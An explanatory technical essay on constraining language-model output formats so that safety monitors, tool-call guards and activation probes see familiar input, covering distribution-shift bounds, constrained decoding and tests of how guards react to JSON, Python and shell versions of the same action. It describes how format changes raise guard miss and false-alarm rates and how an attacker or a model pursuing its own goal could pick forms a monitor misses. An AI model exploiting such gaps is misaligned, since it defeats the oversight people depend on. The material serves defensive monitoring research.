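# Constraining model output formats so that safety monitors stay in distribution

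## What safety monitors assume about the text they read

A safety monitor is an automatic check that reads a language model's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers the model computes while turning inputs into outputs) and flags what may be harmful. Developers run monitors because they cannot yet train a model to refuse every harmful request. Most monitors are also machine-learning systems, and like other such systems, they work best on material that resembles their training data. A monitor that is reliable on English prose may do badly on a few lines of code with the same purpose.

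One response is to restrict the model's output and leave the monitor unchanged. The operator imposes a format constraint, a rule that limits the shape of an output, such as a template, a grammar or a schema. A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields an output must have and the values each may take. For instance, a hotel-booking assistant might have to answer with a tool name, a hotel and two dates, written in JSON, a common notation for structured data. Software can use constrained decoding to enforce the rule as the model writes, giving probability zero to every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format. The operator hopes that the monitor will then keep receiving the kind of text it was trained on.

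### The kinds of monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists what a monitor can observe about an agent (a language model that acts through software tools): the prompt, the actions, the final output, the activations, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. Monitors differ in which of these they read and in how their developers decide when the monitor should raise an alarm.

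A text classifier gives a piece of text a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the text counts as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are small language models trained further on synthetic examples. An older system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the output alone. A newer one reads the output together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time, while the model is still writing. They set the thresholds for both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but on Anthropic's own traffic the older system refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%. A threshold guarantees an error rate only on data similar to the data used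 to set it. These refusal rates also don't measure how many harmful exchanges scored below the threshold.

A language model can be prompted to act as a monitor without further training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) append the suspect text to a fixed set of instructions, send both to a general-purpose model such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and parse the reply. The reply is the verdict, so there is no score or threshold. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a similar monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents. Built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it reviews their tool use and reasoning after each session and passes suspicious cases to people.

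A tool-call guard is any system that approves or blocks an agent's proposed tool call before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard that is a prompted language model and reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the guard to approve a call, and the tool results, which may contain planted instructions. The guard has two stages, which receive the same input but different final instructions. The wording of these instructions affects how readily the guard blocks a call, as a threshold would. The first stage is told to "err on the side of blocking", and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that a monitor flags, was 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls. The second stage reasons at length about the calls that the first one flagged. Adding it cut the false-positive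 rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate, the share of harmful items that a monitor lets through, from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real overreaching actions.

Other guards are trained. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model that reads the user's request, the list of available tools, the history of earlier actions and results, and the candidate action, then writes a label. After the first round of training, the guard blocked too many harmless actions, so the next round gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, it was getting wrong more often. The accuracy gap between the two classes was 8.0 points with this reweighting, compared with 13.0 points for the same training without it. The balance between over-blocking and under-blocking is therefore learned from the training examples and stored in the model's weights, so the operator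 has no ready-made number to adjust when conditions change.

Some guards also can't run unless the action is in a particular form. Four of the guards tested in *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), including StepGuard, take a parsed record of the tool's name and arguments. If the action is written in plain prose, they return no verdict because there is no record to parse.

An activation probe reads no text. It is a small classifier whose training data are the activations of the model under watch. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each number in a list of activations *x* by a learned weight, adds a constant *b*, squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a function σ, and flags the text if

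σ(w·x + b) > τ,

where τ is the threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose τ to minimise a weighted error on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity 2. So τ depends on a sample of data and on a view about which mistakes hurt most.

Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model has already computed. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that one readout takes 9 to 19 microseconds, against 33 seconds per call for a monitor that reads the chain of thought. The probe in that paper decides whether an agent's action may run, so it is also a guard. Such overlaps are common. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a text classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the decision.

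### Shifts of format and shifts of content

All these monitors depend on an assumption about their input, which is built into a threshold, trained weights, or instructions tuned on test cases. An output is in distribution if it resembles the data that the developers used to train the monitor and set its threshold. A distribution shift is a difference between those data and the monitor's input in use. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) uses the common example of a spam filter that is trained on existing users' mail and then applied to a new user with different correspondents and habits. The new user's mail differs from the training data, even though people mostly agree on what spam is.

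In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) divide such shifts into semantic and background shifts, according to which features of the text change. Semantic features bear on the label, as the word "beautifully" does in a film review. Background features, such as genre or style, are statistically independent of the label. A move from film reviews to book reviews is mostly a background shift. A semantic shift occurs when a class that was absent from training appears. They note that the two often happen together.

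For a monitor, a format shift is a background shift, in which the same content or action is written differently. A content shift changes what the outputs say or do, as when a new kind of fraud appears. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested format shift alone by rewriting the same tool calls as Python code and as shell commands while keeping the request, history, label and effect of the action constant. Several specialised guards then blocked many more harmless actions, while the verdicts of large general-purpose models hardly changed.

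Background shifts do not always damage a classifier's performance. In Arora, Huang and He's experiments, a sentiment classifier for film reviews scored 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of businesses. But a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 90.1% to 77.9% when the genre changed. A classifier's own confidence is also an unreliable warning of unfamiliar text. Across nearly all their pairs of background-shifted datasets, confidence was worse at picking out the unfamiliar texts than a separate language model that measured how improbable each text was. *Parallax* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on prompt-injection prose labelled harmless file writes and emails as attacks at a confidence of 1.00.

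A format constraint removes a distribution shift only if the monitor was trained on text in the same format. Forcing a model to write JSON when its monitor was trained only on prose creates a shift instead. The constraint also applies only to what the model writes, so unconstrained user prompts can still shift the inputs to a classifier that reads the prompt alongside the output, or to a probe on activations that depend on the prompt.

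### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that makes these intuitions exact. Call the training distribution S (for source) and the distribution in use T (for target). Let h be the monitor, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the probabilities that it errs on each. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

The first term on the right is the monitor's error on data like its training data. The divergence d depends on a chosen class of classifiers that includes the monitor, such as all linear classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class disagree with some frequency on S and some frequency on T, and d is twice the largest gap between those two frequencies for any pair. If every classifier in the class ignored format, a change in format alone would add nothing to d. The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors on S and on T of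 the best single classifier in the class.

The bound follows from combining three inequalities. The monitor's error on T is at most the best classifier's error on T plus the rate at which the two disagree there. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on S differs from that on T by at most ½d. On S, their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors.

An operator can get a rough estimate of the divergence, without labelling any outputs, by training a classifier to distinguish outputs in the training set from outputs in use. If the classifier does no better than chance, the divergence that such a classifier can detect is small. A format constraint can greatly reduce this estimate, because differences in brackets, field names and layout would otherwise help the classifier identify where an output came from. Estimating λ, however, requires labelled examples from use. In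 their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed λ was negligible and left it out.

A format constraint cannot ensure that λ is small, as an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows. Source points lie evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Target points lie evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. A classifier that assigns label 1 only to points between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes on either set, so λ is 0. If the source points move up by one and the target points move down by one, both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1 and the divergence vanishes. But label 1 is now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is right for one set and wrong for the other, so its two error rates always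 add up to 1, and λ rises to 1.

A schema can cause a similar problem. Suppose the permitted output is a tool name and a branch of code to delete. Most deletions in the training data were unrequested, while most in use come from people tidying up. The records look identical, so no classifier that reads only the record can be right about both. Anthropic accepts a milder version of this loss in its guard for Claude Code, which doesn't see tool results and so cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

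Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a small divergence between the training text and the text seen in use is not enough for any learning method to work reliably without labelled examples from use, even if the correct label for any given output never changes. In practice, someone has to read a sample of real outputs and judge them.

The bound is also less informative for safety because it covers overall error, and harmful outputs are rare. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is wrong only 0.01% of the time. To learn anything about misses, one has to reweight the data so that harmful outputs count for much more than their share.

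### Accidental drift and deliberate choice

A hypothetical monitor catches 95% of harmful outputs that follow the required format and 60% of those that don't. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs that follow the format and 10% of those that don't. Its overall detection rate is the average of 95% and 60%, weighted by the shares of harmful outputs that do and don't follow the format. Its overall false positive rate is the average of 1% and 10%, weighted by the same shares for harmless outputs.

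| | Harmful outputs outside | Harmless outputs outside | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output in the format | 0% | 0% | 95% | 1% |
| Accidental drift | 20% | 20% | 88% | 2.8% |
| Deliberate choice | 100% | 20% | 60% | 2.8% |

If accidental drift moves a fifth of all outputs, harmful and harmless alike, outside the monitor's training distribution, the monitor catches 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of the harmful ones, so misses rise from 5 in 100 to 12. It also flags 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. If whoever is behind the harmful outputs can choose their form, all of them fall outside the distribution and misses rise to 40 in 100.

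The operator may not be able to use the logs to tell these situations apart. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, 20% of all outputs fall outside the format under drift and 20.008% under deliberate choice. A divergence estimate computed on unlabelled outputs would also fail to distinguish them. The difference is that a deliberate choice links an output's form to its label, while a background feature by definition has no such link.

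Anthropic's account of its guard lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, it may be honestly mistaken, it may have read instructions that someone planted in a file or web page, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see the last of these in practice. The first two produce drift, and an average over ordinary traffic describes them fairly. In the other two, an attacker or the model itself may be selecting for whatever the monitor misses. In keeping with this distinction, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a miss rate of 7% on attacks that the firm Apollo Research built to find the guard's failures, and warns against reading that figure as the rate on real traffic.

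The top row of the table also rests on the optimistic assumption that a harmful output pushed into the format is as easy to catch as one that would have taken that form anyway. If the monitor instead catches only 70% of the outputs that the constraint pushes in, fixing the format raises the catch rate from 88% to 90% under drift, and from 60% to 70% under deliberate choice.

### The argument for fixing the format

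The case for a format constraint as a safety measure rests on six premises.

1. A change in surface form alone raises the monitor's error rates. If the monitor handles JSON, Python and prose equally well, there is nothing to repair.
2. The monitor's training data and the data behind its threshold are in the format that the operator imposes.
3. The operator can keep outputs in that format, including the harmful ones, and including those that someone is trying to push out of it.
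4. Harmful content inside the format stays about as easy to detect as it was in the training data. A free-text field, in which any string is valid, puts this in doubt, and so does any other freedom the schema leaves.
5. The model works about as well inside the format as outside it, and remains as ready to refuse a request or to admit that it has no answer.
6. No change to the monitor, or to the form in which its input reaches it, would bring the same gain for less.

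Premises 3 and 4 need only be roughly true for the argument to hold against accidental drift, because a few stray outputs do harm in proportion to their number. But they must hold almost without exception if outputs are chosen deliberately, because an attacker who finds one reliable way around the format can use it every time.

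## How an output format is enforced

A format constraint helps a monitor only if outputs stay in the format. Operators have several ways to achieve this, from a request in the prompt, which the model may not follow, to constrained decoding, which makes it impossible to sample an invalid token.

### Prompting and training

The simplest method is to describe the format in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and rely on the model to follow it. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 JSON schemas, mostly from real software, and gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model an instruction and two examples. The model handled the easy and medium schemas but did much worse on the hard ones, and prompting alone had the lowest compliance rate of the methods they compared. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a GPT-4 model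 from 2023 scored below 40% on the company's test of complex schemas. These are small or old models, and newer ones follow formats better. But other text can still override the prompt, and better models only partly fix this. If an attacker plants a request for a different format in a web page, the model may follow that request instead.

Training makes a model follow a format more often. OpenAI trained its August 2024 GPT-4o model to understand complicated schemas, and the model scored 93% on the same test. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, with the reward based on a validator, a program that checks an output against a schema.

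Whether 93% compliance is good enough depends on why the other 7% of outputs break the format. If the model drifts by accident, the hypothetical monitor from the previous section still catches about 92.6% of harmful outputs, but if an attacker can find the prompts that lead the model out of the format, the monitor catches only 60%.

### Checking, retrying and reformatting

An operator can run the validator on every finished output, discard the invalid ones and sample again. If a fraction *Z* of the model's outputs are valid, this takes 1/*Z* attempts on average, which is about 1.08 when 93% are valid and 100 when 1% are. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of attempts in any one case has no upper limit. The operator therefore needs a rule for when to give up. For safety, the operator must then return nothing, because returning the last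 invalid output would leave the format unenforced.

In exchange for the wasted attempts, the accepted outputs follow the model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs. A valid output that was twice as likely as another before the check is still twice as likely after it. (This holds if every attempt uses the same prompt. Many retry loops add the validator's error message, which changes the distribution.)

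An operator can also let the model answer freely, then ask it or a second model to rewrite the answer in the required format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that this recovers most of the accuracy that open-weight models lose when they answer in the format directly. The rewrite request is still only a prompt, so guaranteeing the format also requires a validator or constrained decoding.

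Reformatting also affects which text the monitor should read. If the rewritten record is a tool call, the monitor should read that record because it is what runs. If the user sees the original prose but the monitor reads only the rewritten version, anything the rewrite leaves out goes unchecked.

### Constrained decoding step by step

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and separate software, the sampler, picks one. In constrained decoding, a program called a grammar engine tracks the output so far and blocks every token that could not lead to a valid result before the sampler picks.

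1. **Compile the schema.** The engine turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid strings, and then into an automaton that reads a string from left to right and tracks what may come next. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states, is enough for a flat record. JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, and for those the engine needs a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to remember which brackets are still open.
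2. **Find the valid next tokens.** A token is valid if at least one continuation after it completes an output that the grammar allows. In OpenAI's example the schema has a single field called "value". An opening brace is valid at the start, but not once the model has written the brace, a quotation mark and "val".
3. **Mask the rest.** The engine sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. **Renormalise.** It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
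5. **Sample.** The sampler picks a token from what is left.
6. **Advance.** The engine adds the token to the output, updates the automaton and goes back to step 2. The token that ends the output is valid only when the output is complete.

Step 2 is hard because a model's tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small language for operations on bits. Once the model has written "bv", only the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor remain possible, but the parser hasn't yet received a complete word. The engine therefore has to track progress within words as well as between them.

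In symbols, let *x* be the prompt and the output so far, p(v | x) the model's probability for the next token *v*, and A(x) the set of valid next tokens. The masked distribution is

q(v | x) = p(v | x) / α(x) if v is in A(x), and 0 otherwise,

where α(x) is the sum of p(v | x) over all tokens in A(x). So α(x) is the probability that the model, left alone, would have picked a valid token at this step. It is called the valid mass below.

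Enforcing a format doesn't have to be slow. On a set of function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30 with the Outlines engine and 6 with the Guidance engine. Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it fills in tokens directly wherever the grammar allows only one option. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to compile a schema.

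Constrained decoding needs access to the model's token probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that it could not be used through OpenAI's interface at the time for this reason. OpenAI and Anthropic now run constrained decoding on their own servers, so an operator who rents a model depends on the provider's engine. Operators who host a model themselves have more choice. *Structured outputs in vLLM* (2025), a Red Hat guide to a widely used open-source server, lists fixed choices, regular expressions, schemas and full grammars as supported constraints. The server can also constrain only part of an output, such as a tool call within ordinary prose, but a monitor that reads the whole output then still receives free text around the call.

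The grammar engine is useful for safety mainly because it is ordinary software that doesn't follow instructions in the prompt. A web page planted by an attacker can change which valid output the model is most likely to produce, but it can't make the engine allow an invalid token.

### The projection tax

Masking changes little when the valid mass α is high. If α is 0.9, the engine scales the surviving probabilities up by about a tenth. If α is 0.01, it multiplies them by 100, and small differences in probability between tokens the model was unlikely to produce now determine what it writes.

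Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p, it is the average of ln(q/p) over outcomes drawn from q. For every token that survives the mask, q/p is exactly 1/α, so the divergence at one step is −ln α. The logarithms add up over a whole output of *T* tokens:

KL(q ‖ p) = E[ −ln α(x₁) − ln α(x₂) − … − ln α(x_T) ],

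where E is the average over outputs written under the mask. Reddy and colleagues call this total the projection tax, because at each step the masked distribution is the projection of the model's distribution onto the valid tokens, meaning the closest distribution to it, in KL divergence, that uses valid tokens only.

Most of the tax can come from punctuation. In one of their examples, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON object that contains only an answer field. The model would normally begin with something like "Ok", so the opening brace has a probability near zero, and the valid mass stays below 0.53 throughout. By the time the model reaches the answer, it has had to write a series of tokens that it would hardly ever have chosen itself. It answers 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14, the value of x.

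### Masking and conditioning

Masking gives different results from sampling freely and keeping only the valid outputs, because it allows any token that can lead to a valid output, however unlikely the model is to produce one from there.

Suppose an output has two tokens. The first is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. The model then writes a valid ending with probability 0.1 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*. Both first tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask allows both, and 60% of masked outputs begin with *a*. Without the mask, the model produces a valid output beginning with *a* with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and one beginning with *b* with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Of these valid outputs, 0.06 / 0.42, or about 14%, begin with *a*.

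Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give the general rule. Let s(x) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from *x*, ends with a valid output. Conditioning on validity turns the probability of the next token into

p(v | x) · s(xv) / s(x),

where xv is *x* with the token *v* added. Masking leaves out the factor s(xv)/s(x) and only renormalises. They prove that the two agree at a given step exactly when s(xv) is the same for every valid token, and that the divergence between them at that step is at most the logarithm of the largest s(xv) divided by the smallest. In the example, this limit is ln 9, or about 2.20, and the actual divergence is 0.556.

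The gap can be much wider. Özgü and colleagues describe a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that begin with 1. A model that assigns equal probability to all five-digit binary strings should produce 00000 in one of every 17 valid outputs. Under a mask, it produces 00000 half the time, because half of its outputs begin with 0 and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0.

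In the two-token example, the projection tax is 0.6 × ln(1/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(1/0.9), or about 1.424. Any method that produces only valid outputs must diverge from the unconstrained model by at least ln(1/0.42), or about 0.868. The remaining 0.556 is the divergence between masking and conditioning, which better sampling can remove. The 0.868 shrinks only if the model becomes more likely to write valid outputs.

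Two systems can therefore use the same schema and still produce different distributions of outputs. In the example, switching from retrying to masking raises the share of outputs that begin with *a* from 14% to 60%, though every output is valid under both methods. If the monitor makes more mistakes on those outputs, its overall error rate goes up. It is safer to set the monitor's threshold on outputs from the decoder that will be used in deployment than on outputs that only share its format.

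Several methods bring masking closer to conditioning. ASAp, which samples repeatedly and corrects its probabilities as it goes, ran up to 20 times slower than plain masking in Özgü and colleagues' tests. Their method, SHIM, trains a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to estimate s(xv) from the parser's state. It then multiplies each valid token's probability by that estimate. On average, SHIM cut the divergence from the conditional distribution to between a quarter and a fifth of masking's, and it took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. They tested it on database queries and formulas about bits, so it is unclear how much it would help with typical tool calls.

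*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model. The model generates outputs under the mask, and training rewards those to which a frozen copy of the model assigns high probability given the input, and from which the copy can best reconstruct the input. On three tasks, using Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, the trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than models that were only masked, when both chose the most likely valid token at each step. Using either reward alone could leave the model worse than no training. Because this method changes the model's internal computations, an operator who uses an activation probe would have to retest it afterwards.

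### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues reduce the tax with draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes an unconstrained draft. The operator adds the draft to the prompt, and the same model or a smaller one writes the final output under the mask. If the draft works through the equation and arrives at 14, a write-up of the result is a likely continuation, so the brace and the field name become likely, and so does the right answer.

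They tested six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic problems, and counted an answer only if it was both correct and in the required format. The average score rose from 32.9% with plain constrained decoding to 43.5% with a draft. The one-billion-parameter model went from 15.2% to 39.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the largest model from 86.4% to 95.2%. They also measured the valid mass on MATH500, a set of harder problems:

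| Model | Valid mass, no draft | Valid mass, with draft | Score, no draft | Score, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.46 | 0.82 | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 31.6% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 41.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.88 | 27.4% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 46.0% | 57.2% |

The draft raised both the valid mass and the score for every model. However, the two Llama models gained the most valid mass and the least accuracy, so these numbers don't support Reddy and colleagues' claim that larger gains in valid mass go with larger gains in accuracy across models. The 0.71 correlation they report between valid mass and correctness across sampled drafts is better evidence of a link, but a majority vote was better than valid mass at choosing among five drafts. A draft probably helps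 in part because the model can reason in its usual way before committing to an answer. Extra length doesn't explain the whole gain, since drafting still scored higher when both methods had the same total number of tokens, although the margin for the 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank to 3.4 points.

The final output is not always faithful to the draft. For the four models that Reddy and colleagues checked, between 16% and 27% of correct drafts led to a wrong final answer. A monitor that reads only the draft could therefore approve something different from what the system then does. A monitor that reads only the final record misses the reasoning, where a harmful intention might be easiest to see. A monitor that reads both has to handle free prose as well as the fixed format, which is the problem the constraint was meant to solve.

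### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees that a *finished* output obeys the grammar that the engine *compiled*. Neither word is a formality.

The compiled grammar may be looser than the schema the operator wrote. Geng and colleagues distinguish schemas that an engine accepts without error, schemas for which its outputs are valid in tests, and schemas for which it allows exactly the outputs that the schema allows. Only the last would justify full confidence, and no finite number of test outputs can establish it. Of the six engines they tested, the best supported twice as many real schemas as the worst. The commercial engines supported few schemas but were very reliable on those they accepted.

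According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for constrained decoding on its Claude models, the decoding engine rejects schemas that refer to themselves, set upper or lower limits on numbers, or limit the length of a string. A schema for a payment tool can thus require the amount to be a number but can't cap it at 100, so the operator has to check that separately. The engine also doesn't guarantee the capitalization of fixed values. If the schema allows "Conversation topic 3", the model may write "Conversation Topic 3" without an error. A guard that looks up exact names in a list could then fail to find a match.

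The guarantee also covers only some of the text, because the grammar for a JSON reply does not apply to the model's thinking or tool calls. An operator has to switch on a separate strict mode for each tool, and a request can include at most 20 strict tools. When schemas are too complex, Anthropic advises developers to reserve strict mode for the tools where a violation would cause real problems. This is sensible for reliability, but an agent with many tools may then send its guard a mixture of constrained and unconstrained calls.

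An unfinished output isn't guaranteed to follow the schema. If the model reaches its token limit partway through a record, the record may be cut off. A refusal also overrides the schema. In one of Reddy and colleagues' comparisons, 90.8% to 98.0% of outputs followed the schema under plain constrained decoding, depending on the model. They don't explain the shortfall, though truncation would cause one.

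Finally, a valid record can be false or harmful. OpenAI warned from the start that the model may still fill the fields with wrong values. The hotel-booking assistant from the previous section can produce valid JSON that books the wrong hotel on the wrong dates. If its schema has a free-text field for special requests, the model can write anything there that it could have written without a schema.

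### Forced tokens and the model's activations

An activation probe reads the model's internal activations. Constrained decoding doesn't change these at the step where the engine applies the mask, because the model has already computed them and turned them into token probabilities, and the mask changes only the probabilities. At the next step, the model takes the chosen token as input, and from then on its activations depend on a token that it might almost never have chosen without the mask.

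These activations are, however, the same ones the model would have had if it had written the same text freely after the same prompt. The mask could therefore mislead a probe only through the text it produces. If the developers trained the probe on records that the model wrote without the mask, and the mask now forces records that the model would rarely write, the activations may be unlike those in the probe's training data, even though the format is identical. The risk should be greatest where the valid mass is low, and a draft might reduce the risk by making the forced tokens less surprising.

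This is an inference from how the decoder works. Reddy and colleagues show that forcing tokens makes a model produce low-probability text and changes its answers, but they did not test a probe. A direct test would compare a probe's error rates on records written with and without the mask, using the same prompts and schema.

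## How format changes the verdicts of text and tool-call classifiers

The case for constraining output formats assumes that format alone, meaning the notation or style used to express the same content or action, changes a monitor's error rates. Ordinary logs can't show this, because an agent that writes shell commands is usually doing different work from one that fills in booking forms. Testing it requires writing the same action in several notations and holding everything else constant.

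### The same action in JSON, Python and shell

ToolRosetta is a test of how format changes classifiers' verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built it from the TS-Bench benchmark, which Mou, Xue and colleagues introduced in *ToolSafe* (2026). Each item in TS-Bench represents one step of an agent's work and contains the user's request, the available tools, the history so far, the agent's proposed next action, and a label for how safe that action is. The action consists of a short rationale, a tool name and the arguments in JSON.

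A program rewrote only the action. If the original called reserve_hotel, the Python version called a general tool, execute_python, with a line of code that made the same reservation. The shell version passed an equivalent command to execute_bash. The program then parsed each new version and checked that the result exactly matched the original tool and arguments. The program could rewrite the arguments in 6,764 of the 7,182 steps, and all of these passed the check.

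Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran two placebos. One added a space to the end of the action, and the other added the general tool to the list of available tools without using it. Placebos are necessary because trivial changes can flip a guard's verdict. The extra space alone flipped 3.4% of the verdicts of TS-Guard, Mou and colleagues' guard, on one dataset. Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtracted the placebo's flips from the flips they counted for each rewritten form.

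The table gives results for ten guards on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The paper counts eleven because it includes Gemini a second time, with the user's request withheld. The first five are specialised agent guards, and the others are prompted general-purpose models. Changes are in percentage points.

| Guard | Harmless actions blocked, JSON | Change, Python | Change, shell | Change in harmful actions caught, shell |
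|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
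| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Four of the five specialised guards blocked far more harmless actions when the agent wrote shell commands. TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29%, and AgentDoG blocked more than 90% of harmless actions. The rates for StepGuard and the general-purpose models barely changed. None of Gemini's verdicts on AgentDojo changed under either form.

A guard can give stable verdicts across formats and still perform poorly. Qwen, for example, blocked about a third of harmless actions in every form. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron were at a disadvantage because their developers built them to judge plans or whole runs, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt them to single steps. The fairest comparison is between TS-Guard and StepGuard, which were both built to judge single steps.

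The shell form raised TS-Guard's false-positive rate by 37.8 points on Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks on agents. This was considerably more than on AgentDojo, even though TS-Guard was already familiar with Agent Security Bench's content. Mou and colleagues had trained it partly on three of the benchmark's domains, and it classified 95% of steps correctly on the remaining seven.

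But unfamiliarity alone doesn't predict how much a format harms a classifier's accuracy. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also had a language model restate each action as a plain sentence, which looks less like TS-Guard's training data than a command inside a JSON field does. Yet TS-Guard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo didn't change. The Python form, which uses the same kind of general tool as the shell form, had only a quarter of the shell form's effect. Perhaps TS-Guard has learned to treat shell commands as a sign of danger, but nobody has tested this.

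A schema that only required the agent to produce valid tool calls would have let through every Python and shell version in this experiment, because each was a well-formed call with JSON arguments and the code or command in a free-text field. To keep TS-Guard in distribution, the operator would have to replace the general tools with a separate typed tool for each kind of action.

### False alarms and missed attacks

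Most of the harm was over-blocking. With the shell form, TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of the 868 harmless AgentDojo steps. Of the 352 unsafe steps, it missed three that it had caught in JSON form, but caught more than three that it had previously missed. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent missed no additional attacks. Llama 4 Maverick had the most new misses, nine, but it also had more new catches than new misses. Restoring the JSON form would therefore make an agent behind TS-Guard much more usable, but would also let a few more attacks through.

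TS-Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful actions it catches and the share of harmless actions it lets through, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. Demirkiran and Ernstberger argue from this drop that TS-Guard lost some of its ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and did not merely become more cautious. But a lower threshold could also explain the drop, because it raises both detections and false alarms, and balanced accuracy falls whenever false alarms rise faster. A comparison at equal false-positive rates would separate the two explanations. The difference matters because an operator can move a threshold back but can't restore lost discrimination that way.

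False alarms accumulate over a task. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of StepGuard on AgentDojo, an agent made about four guarded calls per task. If errors on different calls were independent, a guard that blocks 7.8% of harmless calls would leave about 72% of harmless four-call tasks uninterrupted, and one that blocks 29% would leave about 25%.

How much harm an interruption does depends on what happens next. Mou and colleagues send the guard's reasons back to the agent so that it can try another approach. They report that this raised the completion of harmless tasks by about 10% when the agent was under prompt-injection attack. If a guard blocks too much and ends the task each time, the operator will be tempted to loosen it or turn it off, and attacks will then get through.

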